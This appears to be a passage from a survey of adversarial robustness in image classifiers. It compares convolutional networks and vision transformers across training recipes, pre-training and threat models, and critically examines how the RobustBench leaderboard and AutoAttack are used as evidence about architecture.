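| ViT-S | 31.8 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 45.9 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

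With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T leads ViT-S by 3.2 points when both start from random weights, trails by 2.1 after pre-training, and leads by 3.5 once both use heavy augmentation. A comparison made only after pre-training would therefore favor the transformer. These appear to be single runs, but if the two networks disagree on a fifth of the images, the sampling error of each difference is only about 0.6 points, so the choice of test images alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

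Pre-training is a serious confounder because it helps transformers more than convolutional networks. It adds 9.9 points to ViT-S with the convolutional stem and 4.6 to the corresponding ConvNeXt-T. The transformer would appear 6.7 points better if only it had pre-training, and 7.8 points worse if only the convolutional network did. The pre-training used the same ImageNet images as the adversarial training, so a paper could accurately report "no extra data" for both networks even if only one was pre-trained.

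The heavy augmentation that Debenedetti and colleagues had removed also became useful after pre-training, adding about 5 points to ConvNeXt-T. In both studies, ConvNeXt training with heavy augmentation failed when it started from random weights. ViT-S gains nothing from the augmentation in 50 epochs but over 4 points when training continues to 300. The transformer therefore looks worse in a comparison at 50 epochs than in one at 300.

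Differences in training recipe across papers change a transformer's robust accuracy more than replacing it with a convolutional network does. Singh and colleagues list ViT-S networks from four groups, all with 22.1 million parameters and the standard stem. Their robust accuracy ranges from 36.56% to 44.04%, a spread of 7.48 points. Under the longest recipe in the table, ConvNeXt-T leads ViT-S by 4.6 points when both use patch stems and by 1.4 points when both use convolutional stems.

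### Attention or layout

ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S differ in layout as well as in their use of attention. ConvNeXt's stages work on progressively coarser grids, like a ResNet's, while ViT keeps the same grid throughout. The isotropic ConvNeXt in the table separates these two differences, because it has a transformer's layout but uses convolutions in place of attention.

With patch stems, this network and ViT-S are within 0.7 points of each other under all four recipes, so replacing attention with convolution makes almost no difference. ConvNeXt-T, which also uses convolutions but has stages, leads the isotropic version by 2.7 to 8.0 points. It has 28% more parameters but needs about 5% more arithmetic, so the staged layout probably explains most of the lead. Results for Swin, a transformer with stages, support this. Singh and colleagues list a Swin-B and a ConvNeXt-B that another group had trained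 for 300 epochs with three attack steps. The Swin-B scored 56.16% and the ConvNeXt-B 55.82%.

With convolutional stems, ViT-S leads the isotropic ConvNeXt by 0.9 to 2.5 points, so attention may help a little there. The stem itself adds 2.6 points to ViT-S when training starts from random weights and 4.1 to 5.2 points in the other columns. The 2.6 points are the cleaner estimate of the stem's effect, because part of the larger gains may come from the pre-training. No trained networks with convolutional stems were available, so Singh and colleagues added new stems to existing networks and trained them for another 100 epochs on clean images.

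The threat model can matter more than any of the factors above. Singh and colleagues also tested the two networks that Bai and colleagues had found equally robust, using attacks that neither network had trained against. Under an attack that could change the image by a total Euclidean distance of up to 2, the transformer scored 41.40% and the ResNet-50 18.16%. This gap isn't a fixed property of convolutions, since a convolutional stem raised ConvNeXt-T, trained from random weights, from 28.9% to 40.2% under this attack. The same stem added only half a point under the standard attack.

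For larger networks, the ranking reverses between the two threat models. After 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem beats the corresponding ViT-B by 1.48 points under the standard attack, but ViT-B leads by 7.18 points under the Euclidean attack. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither type of network is clearly better.

### Forty pre-trained networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is a much larger study of pre-training. It adapts 40 pre-trained networks to six small image datasets, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. On each dataset, it trains every network with both plain adversarial training and TRADES, and applies each method in three ways: to all the weights for 50 epochs, to all the weights for 5 epochs, and to only the final layer for 50 epochs. That makes 1,440 configurations. Testing each on clean images, corrupted images and three kinds of attack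 gives 7,200 measurements, which implies that each configuration was run only once.

Unlike most architecture studies, this one tuned every configuration separately. An automatic search chose the learning rates, weight decays and whether to use a cosine schedule. The search was limited to 140 minutes of compute per configuration, so slower networks got fewer trials. All networks used AdamW, which may have hurt the ordinary ResNet-50. That network ranked 64th and 65th of 80 with the two losses.

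A ConvNeXt-B ranked highest among the networks that had all their weights trained for 50 epochs. It was pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, and adapted with TRADES. Two hybrids of convolution and attention came next, and the best pure transformer came sixth. The study concludes that convolutional networks with supervised pre-training often do best.

The full rankings also show how much this depends on pre-training. The following table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over all six datasets and five kinds of test, calculated from the published totals. The leads are calculated from unrounded figures.

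| Pre-training | ConvNeXt-B, TRADES | ViT-B, TRADES | ConvNeXt lead, TRADES | ConvNeXt lead, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 54.7 | 41.7 | 13.1 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.4 | 30.9 | 24.5 | 20.1 |
| ImageNet-22k | 66.0 | 30.7 | 35.3 | 24.2 |
| ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | 56.7 | 25.9 | 30.8 | 25.4 |
| Images with captions | 64.7 | 42.8 | 21.9 | 22.9 |
| Images with captions, then ImageNet | 48.8 | 50.8 | −2.0 | 13.1 |

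ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but with TRADES the gap ranges from a 35.3-point lead to a 2.0-point deficit. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-22k instead of ImageNet raises ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 11 points and lowers ViT-B's by 11. The rows are not perfectly matched, because the pre-trained networks came from different groups that used different augmentation. In the last row, ConvNeXt-B also had an extra round of training on a 12,000-class version of ImageNet.

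ViT-B is also a poor representative of transformers here. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B were both pre-trained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet. Swin-B averages 60.2% with TRADES and 55.9% with plain adversarial training, while ConvNeXt-B averages 56.7% and 50.4%. ConvNeXt-B still places slightly higher with both training methods in the study's ranking, which is based on how many other configurations each configuration beats on each test. The comparison between stage-based networks is close to a tie, as it was on ImageNet.

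Averages by architecture are harder to interpret because the transformer average includes four networks pre-trained on images alone, without labels or captions, and no convolutional network was pre-trained this way.

How the networks were adapted mattered most. The best average accuracy was 66% after 50 epochs of training all the weights, but only 26% after 5. The best network also depended on the method of adaptation. The ConvNeXt-B that ranked first after 50 epochs ranked 57th after 5, when adversarially pre-trained networks took the top four places. When only the final layer was trained, an adversarially pre-trained DeiT-S came first. The study doesn't measure how much architecture, size, loss and pre-training each contributed to the remaining variation, so it doesn't rank them overall.

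### Blaming the architecture for a poor result

Confounded comparisons still appear. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways of generating training attacks and tests them on ResNets, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy are substantially lower on the transformer than on the convolutional networks for every training method. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, arguing that transformers lack the built-in assumptions of convolutions and underfit small datasets, and that attention makes gradients too noisy to generate good attacks.

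Their experimental settings give the same batch size (32), learning rate (0.0003) and training length (100 epochs) for all the networks, and describe no separate tuning, augmentation or pre-training for the transformer. The patch size also looks unsuitable. The paper gives an input dimension of 3,072 for CIFAR-10, which implies that the images were kept at their original 32 × 32 pixels, so patches of 16 × 16 pixels would divide each image into only four.

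Wei and colleagues measured how much the size of the input gradient varies between batches. The relative variation was 0.345 for ViT-B/16, 0.268 for DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for ResNet-18. But poor training alone may make a network's gradients noisier, so the measurement can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the recipe. Repeating it on a ViT-B with smaller patches, pre-training and its own learning rate would be more informative.

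Other transformers have done well on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues report 90.06% clean and 56.14% robust accuracy at 8/255 for Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT-S, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and 92.72% and 55.97% for their own ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem. (Wei and colleagues' robust accuracies aren't comparable with these, because their AutoAttack limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5.) XCiT has a different architecture from ViT-B/16, and the ImageNet training gave it far more data. The drop may therefore be real for a ViT-B/16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but it is not evidence that transformers in general are less robust.

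## RobustBench as evidence about architecture

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks published networks by robust accuracy and lists the architecture of each. It standardises the test but not the training recipe, which each network's developers choose themselves. Using two entries from different papers to judge which architecture works better is therefore nearly always an unmatched comparison.

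### What the organisers fix

Croce and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, fix the threat model for each dataset. An attack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by up to 4/255 on ImageNet. Separate tables cover perturbations of limited Euclidean length and ordinary image corruptions such as fog. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the figures reported in each paper. On ImageNet they use a fixed random sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images, because the attack is slow. Evaluating a single WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 took almost twelve hours on one graphics processor.

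RobustBench also restricts which defences can enter. A network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, and it must classify images without using randomness or running an optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often obstruct gradient attacks without making the network much more robust. A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained weights, which can be shared privately.

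This makes the test very repeatable. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the same WRN-28-10 with four random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.016 points. Gowal and colleagues found a spread about fourteen times as large, 0.23 points, between training runs. A leaderboard entry normally represents one trained network, so it doesn't show this variation.

The test conditions also differ between entries in two ways. Seven CIFAR-10 entries carry a note that they use a bound of 0.031 instead of 8/255, which raises their scores by about a third of a point. On ImageNet, networks may use any image resolution. Croce and colleagues treat resolution as a design choice like the architecture, but Xie and colleagues gained between 1.8 and 3.9 points on a ResNet-50 just by using larger images.

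### One row, column by column

The row for the largest network of Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues looked like this on 2 April 2026:

| Column | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 12 | Position by best known robust accuracy |
| Method | *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | The paper, with a note that training used 100 million generated images |
| Standard accuracy | 88.74% | Clean accuracy |
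| AutoAttack robust accuracy | 66.11% | Result of the standard test |
| Best known robust accuracy | 66.10% | Lowest result under any attack, here from the paper's own evaluation |
| AA eval. potentially unreliable | × | No warning about the AutoAttack result |
| Extra data | × | No real images from outside CIFAR-10 |
| Architecture | WideResNet-70-16 | Type, depth and width |
| Venue | NeurIPS 2021 | Where the paper appeared |

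The × under "Extra data" is easy to misread because it covers both networks trained on the 50,000 original images alone and networks trained on hundreds of millions of generated ones. The first-ranked network, at 73.71%, has an ×. So does the best network that used no extra images, real or generated, which ranks 38th at 58.09%. Filtering the table for entries without extra data therefore keeps both networks, although their training data differ enormously and their scores are 15.6 points apart.

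The row doesn't give the weight decay, schedule, batch size, weight averaging or training attack. The submission file doesn't include these details either. The example file that Croce and colleagues publish has twelve fields, and the only one about the recipe is a yes-or-no entry for additional data. The architecture column can also leave out the activation function. One entry is listed as "WideResNet-28-10-PSSiLU", but the WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with SiLU is listed only as "WideResNet-70-16".

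The notes under the paper titles are helpful but easy to misread. They list 300 million generated images for both networks from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the larger one on 500 million images. Presumably 300 million is the number of different images, and 500 million is the total the network saw, counting repeats.

### The leading entries

These were the top three RobustBench entries on each dataset, with best known robust accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR-10 results are from 2 April 2026 and the CIFAR-100 results are from 3 April. The ImageNet results are from the RobustBench documentation as of 22 May 2026, which lists slightly fewer networks than the full leaderboard. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator to an already trained network, and *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines a robust network with an accurate one.

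| Dataset | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16, 73.71 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, 73.10 | WRN-82-8, 71.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16, 42.66 | WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse, 42.25 | MixedNUTS, 41.80 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L, 59.68 | Swin-L, 59.56 | Swin-L with MeanSparse, 58.92 |

The first two ImageNet networks have the same architecture, and the difference between them amounts to six of the 5,000 test images.

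The leaderboard also leaves out some of the best results, because it depends largely on researchers submitting their networks. The CIFAR-10 table omits the 60.07% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached without added images and the 61.10% of Huang and colleagues, both of which would beat the 58.09% in 38th place. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% for a transformer with about a billion parameters trained on about a billion images. The documentation's ImageNet table omits this too. The result wouldn't show what model size alone contributes, because the dataset grew along with the model.

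### Why ranking by architecture misleads

If the benefit of size is estimated by averaging all the CIFAR-10 rows for each architecture, WRN-70-16 seems to be 10.3 points more robust than WRN-28-10. The eight ordinary WRN-70-16 entries average 63.9%, while the twenty WRN-28-10 entries, leaving out the one that never had adversarial training, average 53.7%.

Much of this gap comes from old defences that failed. Four WRN-28-10 entries score below 37%, and one of them scores zero. Using medians instead of averages reduces the gap to 5.4 points. But in the five papers with entries for both sizes, the larger network leads by only 3.0 points on average. The median gap still overstates the benefit of the larger network by more than two points because researchers have mostly trained it with newer recipes and more data.

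The top of the table has the same problem. All ten leading CIFAR-10 entries date from 2023 or later and use generated images, and eight contain a wide residual network with at least 70 layers. The best score among papers from 2019 was 59.53%, from a WRN-28-10 trained with extra real images, and the record has since risen by 14.2 points. The best WRN-28-10 now reaches 67.73%, so 8.2 of those points came without any change in depth or width. The other 6.0 points can't all be attributed to larger networks, because those networks also had more images or longer training.

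A small network with a good training recipe can outrank a large one. A PreActResNet-18 (a ResNet-18 with its layers in a slightly different order) trained with 100 million generated images scores 58.50%. It beats every listed network trained on the original images alone, including two WRN-70-16s that each have more than twenty times as many parameters.

Scores for a single architecture can also differ more than scores for different architectures. WRN-34-10 networks trained without extra real or generated images range from 44.04%, for Mądry and colleagues' network, to 58.04%, excluding entries that score even lower. On ImageNet, four groups trained a Swin-B and got 38.30%, 51.56%, 55.90% and 56.16%. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports one of these Swin-B results, as well as results for the larger Swin-L and a ConvNeXt-L. Swin-L, a transformer,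 scored 1.08 points higher than ConvNeXt-L, compared with a gap of 17.9 points between the best and worst Swin-B.

The leaderboard also lists a "WideResNet-A4" from Huang and colleagues, presumably their largest RobustResNet or a close relative, at 65.79% with real extra images. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 has 65.87%. Under Huang and colleagues' baseline recipe, RobustResNet-A4 had led a WRN-70-16 by 3.49 points. This is another case in which the lead disappears when the wide network has a strong recipe, but the near tie doesn't prove that the designs are equally good, because the two leaderboard networks had different recipes.

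### Several sizes from one paper

The most useful architectural evidence on the site comes from papers that submitted more than one size. Authors usually train these networks with the same code and much the same method, which removes most of the recipe differences. Two papers from the group of Gowal and Rebuffi trained several sizes with generated images (best known robust accuracy in per cent):

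| Network | *Fixing Data Augmentation*, 1 million images | Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 100 million images |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66 | 58.50 |
| WRN-28-10 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 66.10 |
| WRN-106-16 | 64.58 | – |

In the right-hand column, the step from PreActResNet-18 to WRN-28-10 adds 4.88 points of robust accuracy but only 0.15 points of clean accuracy. The next step adds 2.72 points of robust accuracy and 1.24 points of clean accuracy. Increasing model size therefore seems to help mainly by making correct predictions more stable in the first step and by making more predictions correct in the second.

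The left-hand column includes a rare test of depth at constant width. Going from 70 to 106 layers adds about 150 million parameters and gains 0.38 points, little more than one standard error if single runs vary by 0.23 points. The change raises the depth share from 0.41 to 0.52, so Huang and colleagues' rule would predict an improvement even without the extra parameters. The small gain gives little reason to make a network this large any deeper, though it doesn't refute the rule, which comes from much smaller networks.

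Training is not perfectly matched across sizes. In the project's documentation, the names of the three larger networks in the left-hand column include "cutmix" but the PreActResNet-18's name does not, so the smallest network probably trained without that augmentation. Perhaps its authors found that CutMix didn't help a small network, in which case this step is closer to a comparison of separately tuned networks. The leaderboard doesn't give the training length for any network in either column.

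The two CIFAR-10 entries from Wang and colleagues differ more. The WRN-70-16 scores 70.69% and the WRN-28-10 scores 67.31%, a gap of 3.38 points. But the larger network used 50 million generated images and the smaller one used 20 million. The smaller one also trained for 400 more epochs, with batches twice as large. The leaderboard omits their WRN-28-10 trained on 50 million images, which scored slightly lower than the listed one. On CIFAR-100, both entries used 50 million images, so at least the amount of data is matched.

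For width alone, four papers submitted both WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 without adding images: *LTD* (2021), *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2021), *LAS-AT* (2022) and *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024). These are their results, again in per cent:

| Paper | Dataset | WRN-34-10 | WRN-34-20 | Gain from width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LTD* | CIFAR-10 | 56.94 | 57.71 | 0.77 |
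| *Data filtering* | CIFAR-10 | 57.30 | 58.09 | 0.79 |
| *Learnable Boundary* | CIFAR-10 | 52.86 | 53.57 | 0.71 |
| *Learnable Boundary* | CIFAR-100 | 29.33 | 30.20 | 0.87 |
| *LAS-AT* | CIFAR-100 | 30.77 | 31.91 | 1.14 |

Width probably helps a little under these recipes. The three CIFAR-10 gains average 0.76 points with a standard error of about 0.19, though each one could be partly luck. They are consistent with the gains Pang and colleagues measured with plain adversarial training. Selection may exaggerate the gains here, because researchers have little reason to submit a larger network that did worse than the smaller one.

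*Learnable Boundary* has three WRN-34-10 entries on CIFAR-100, with robust accuracies of 27.16%, 29.33% and 31.20%. The 29.33% entry is the better match for the wide network because the documentation gives both the same label. The 31.20% entry also used adversarial weight perturbation, and the wide network would appear a point worse in comparison.

### Attacking the released networks again

About three quarters of the CIFAR-10 networks can be downloaded from a collection called the Model Zoo. Anyone can load one with a few lines of code and test it in a new way. The main benefit for an architecture study is that researchers can record which images each network classifies correctly under attack, and use this to calculate the sampling error of one network's lead over another.

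A new attack can also show whether one network's lead over another was an artefact of the old attack. On CIFAR-100, the MALT attack lowered the score of Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 from 42.67% to 42.66% and that of their WRN-28-10 from 38.83% to 38.77%. The larger network's lead grew by 0.05 points, so this lead at least doesn't depend on AutoAttack's choice of attacks. Measuring seed noise or the effect of the recipe would still require training the networks again.

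### Adaptation to AutoAttack

Because AutoAttack is public and fixed, researchers can end up designing defences that beat it without being more robust. To address this, the organisers invite others to submit stronger attacks, and they rank entries by the lowest result, shown in the column for the best known robust accuracy. AutoAttack also displays a warning when its gradient-free attack lowers robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points.

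For most CIFAR-10 entries, the two robust accuracies are equal or nearly so. They differ by more than half a point in only four of 98 (in per cent):

| Network | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 with k-winners-take-all | 18.50 | 7.40 |
| WRN-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| RaWRN-70-16 with MeanSparse | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 75.28 | 73.10 |

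All four have an unusual component. K-winners-take-all is an activation function that keeps only the largest values in a layer, and a neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. RaWRN-70-16 is Peng and colleagues' network. So AutoAttack tends to fail on the kind of entry presented as an architectural advance.

In three of the four cases, the leaderboard also lists the network without the added component, and the apparent gain becomes a loss under stronger attacks. Adding the neural ODE block to a WRN-70-16 that scores 66.56% seemed to gain 4.7 points, but attacks prepared on the original network and transferred to the new one lowered its score to 64.20%. MeanSparse seemed to add 1.6 points to the WRN-94-16 and 1.0 to the RaWRN-70-16, but attacks that replace the operator's gradient with a more useful approximation left the two networks 0.6 and 2.1 points below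 the originals.

A model can have the same score in the AutoAttack and best known columns either because a stronger attack failed to lower it or because nobody tried one. This matters little for an ordinary wide residual network, since the extra attacks by Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues never lowered a score by more than 0.13 points. But a model with a new type of layer needs to be tested with an attack designed for that layer before its AutoAttack score can count as evidence.

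### Reuse of the test set and the realism of the attack

Hundreds of researchers have developed methods using the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and some of their choices may suit those images in particular. Croce and colleagues tested the networks on other collections with the same ten classes and found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlates clearly with robust accuracy there. This is good evidence that large differences carry over to other images, but much weaker evidence that a one-point lead does. One collection, CIFAR-10.1, has only about 2,000 images, so if two networks' results differ on a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.7 points.

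Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detection algorithms and human observers can spot them almost perfectly. They also argue that results on small images don't carry over to larger ones, where the attacks are even easier to detect.

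One reply is that a detector is a separate defence, and an attacker who knows about it can try to fool both it and the classifier. Croce and colleagues also concede much of the point about realism. They call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. A later, small study with human participants gives the criticism some support. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people's accuracy on attacked images also levels off near 90%, because some of the images no longer match their original labels. The best network is still 16 points below that, so invalid images do not yet prevent the leaderboard from distinguishing good networks from better ones.

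The point about image size matters more for architecture than the point about detection. Wide residual networks hold nearly all the top places on CIFAR-10, while Swin and ConvNeXt networks lead on ImageNet. Only three of the CIFAR-10 entries are transformers, all from Debenedetti and colleagues, so that table provides very little evidence about how transformers compare with convolutional networks on small images.

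### Benchmarks designed to compare architectures

*RobustART* (2021) criticises existing benchmarks for comparing defence methods when slight differences in architecture or general training technique can outweigh the gain from a defence. It covers more than a thousand architectures on ImageNet and studies architecture and training techniques as separate factors. It appears to use ordinary training for its main architecture comparison and to examine adversarial training separately, as one of the training techniques.

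If so, the comparison can show which designs are less fragile when nobody has tried to make them robust, but not which design benefits most from adversarial training. Such training can erase a lead like the one Bai and colleagues' transformer had after ordinary training.

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) controlled the architecture more tightly by using NAS-Bench-201, a collection of small networks built from one repeated cell. Each cell has six connections, and each connection can be one of five operations, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ designs, or 6,466 distinct networks after removing equivalent ones. Jung and colleagues attacked all 6,466 and found that networks with the same number of parameters ranged from 20% to 41% in mean robust accuracy.

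The dataset covers every design in the search space, including the ones that did badly, which authors can leave off a leaderboard. The networks also share a training recipe, so differences in weight decay or training length can't explain the range. But that recipe is again ordinary training, and the averages include perturbations far smaller than 8/255. The dataset is good evidence that the arrangement of layers affects how easily an undefended network fails. Because it covers only one recipe, it can't show whether the same designs would do best after adversarial training.
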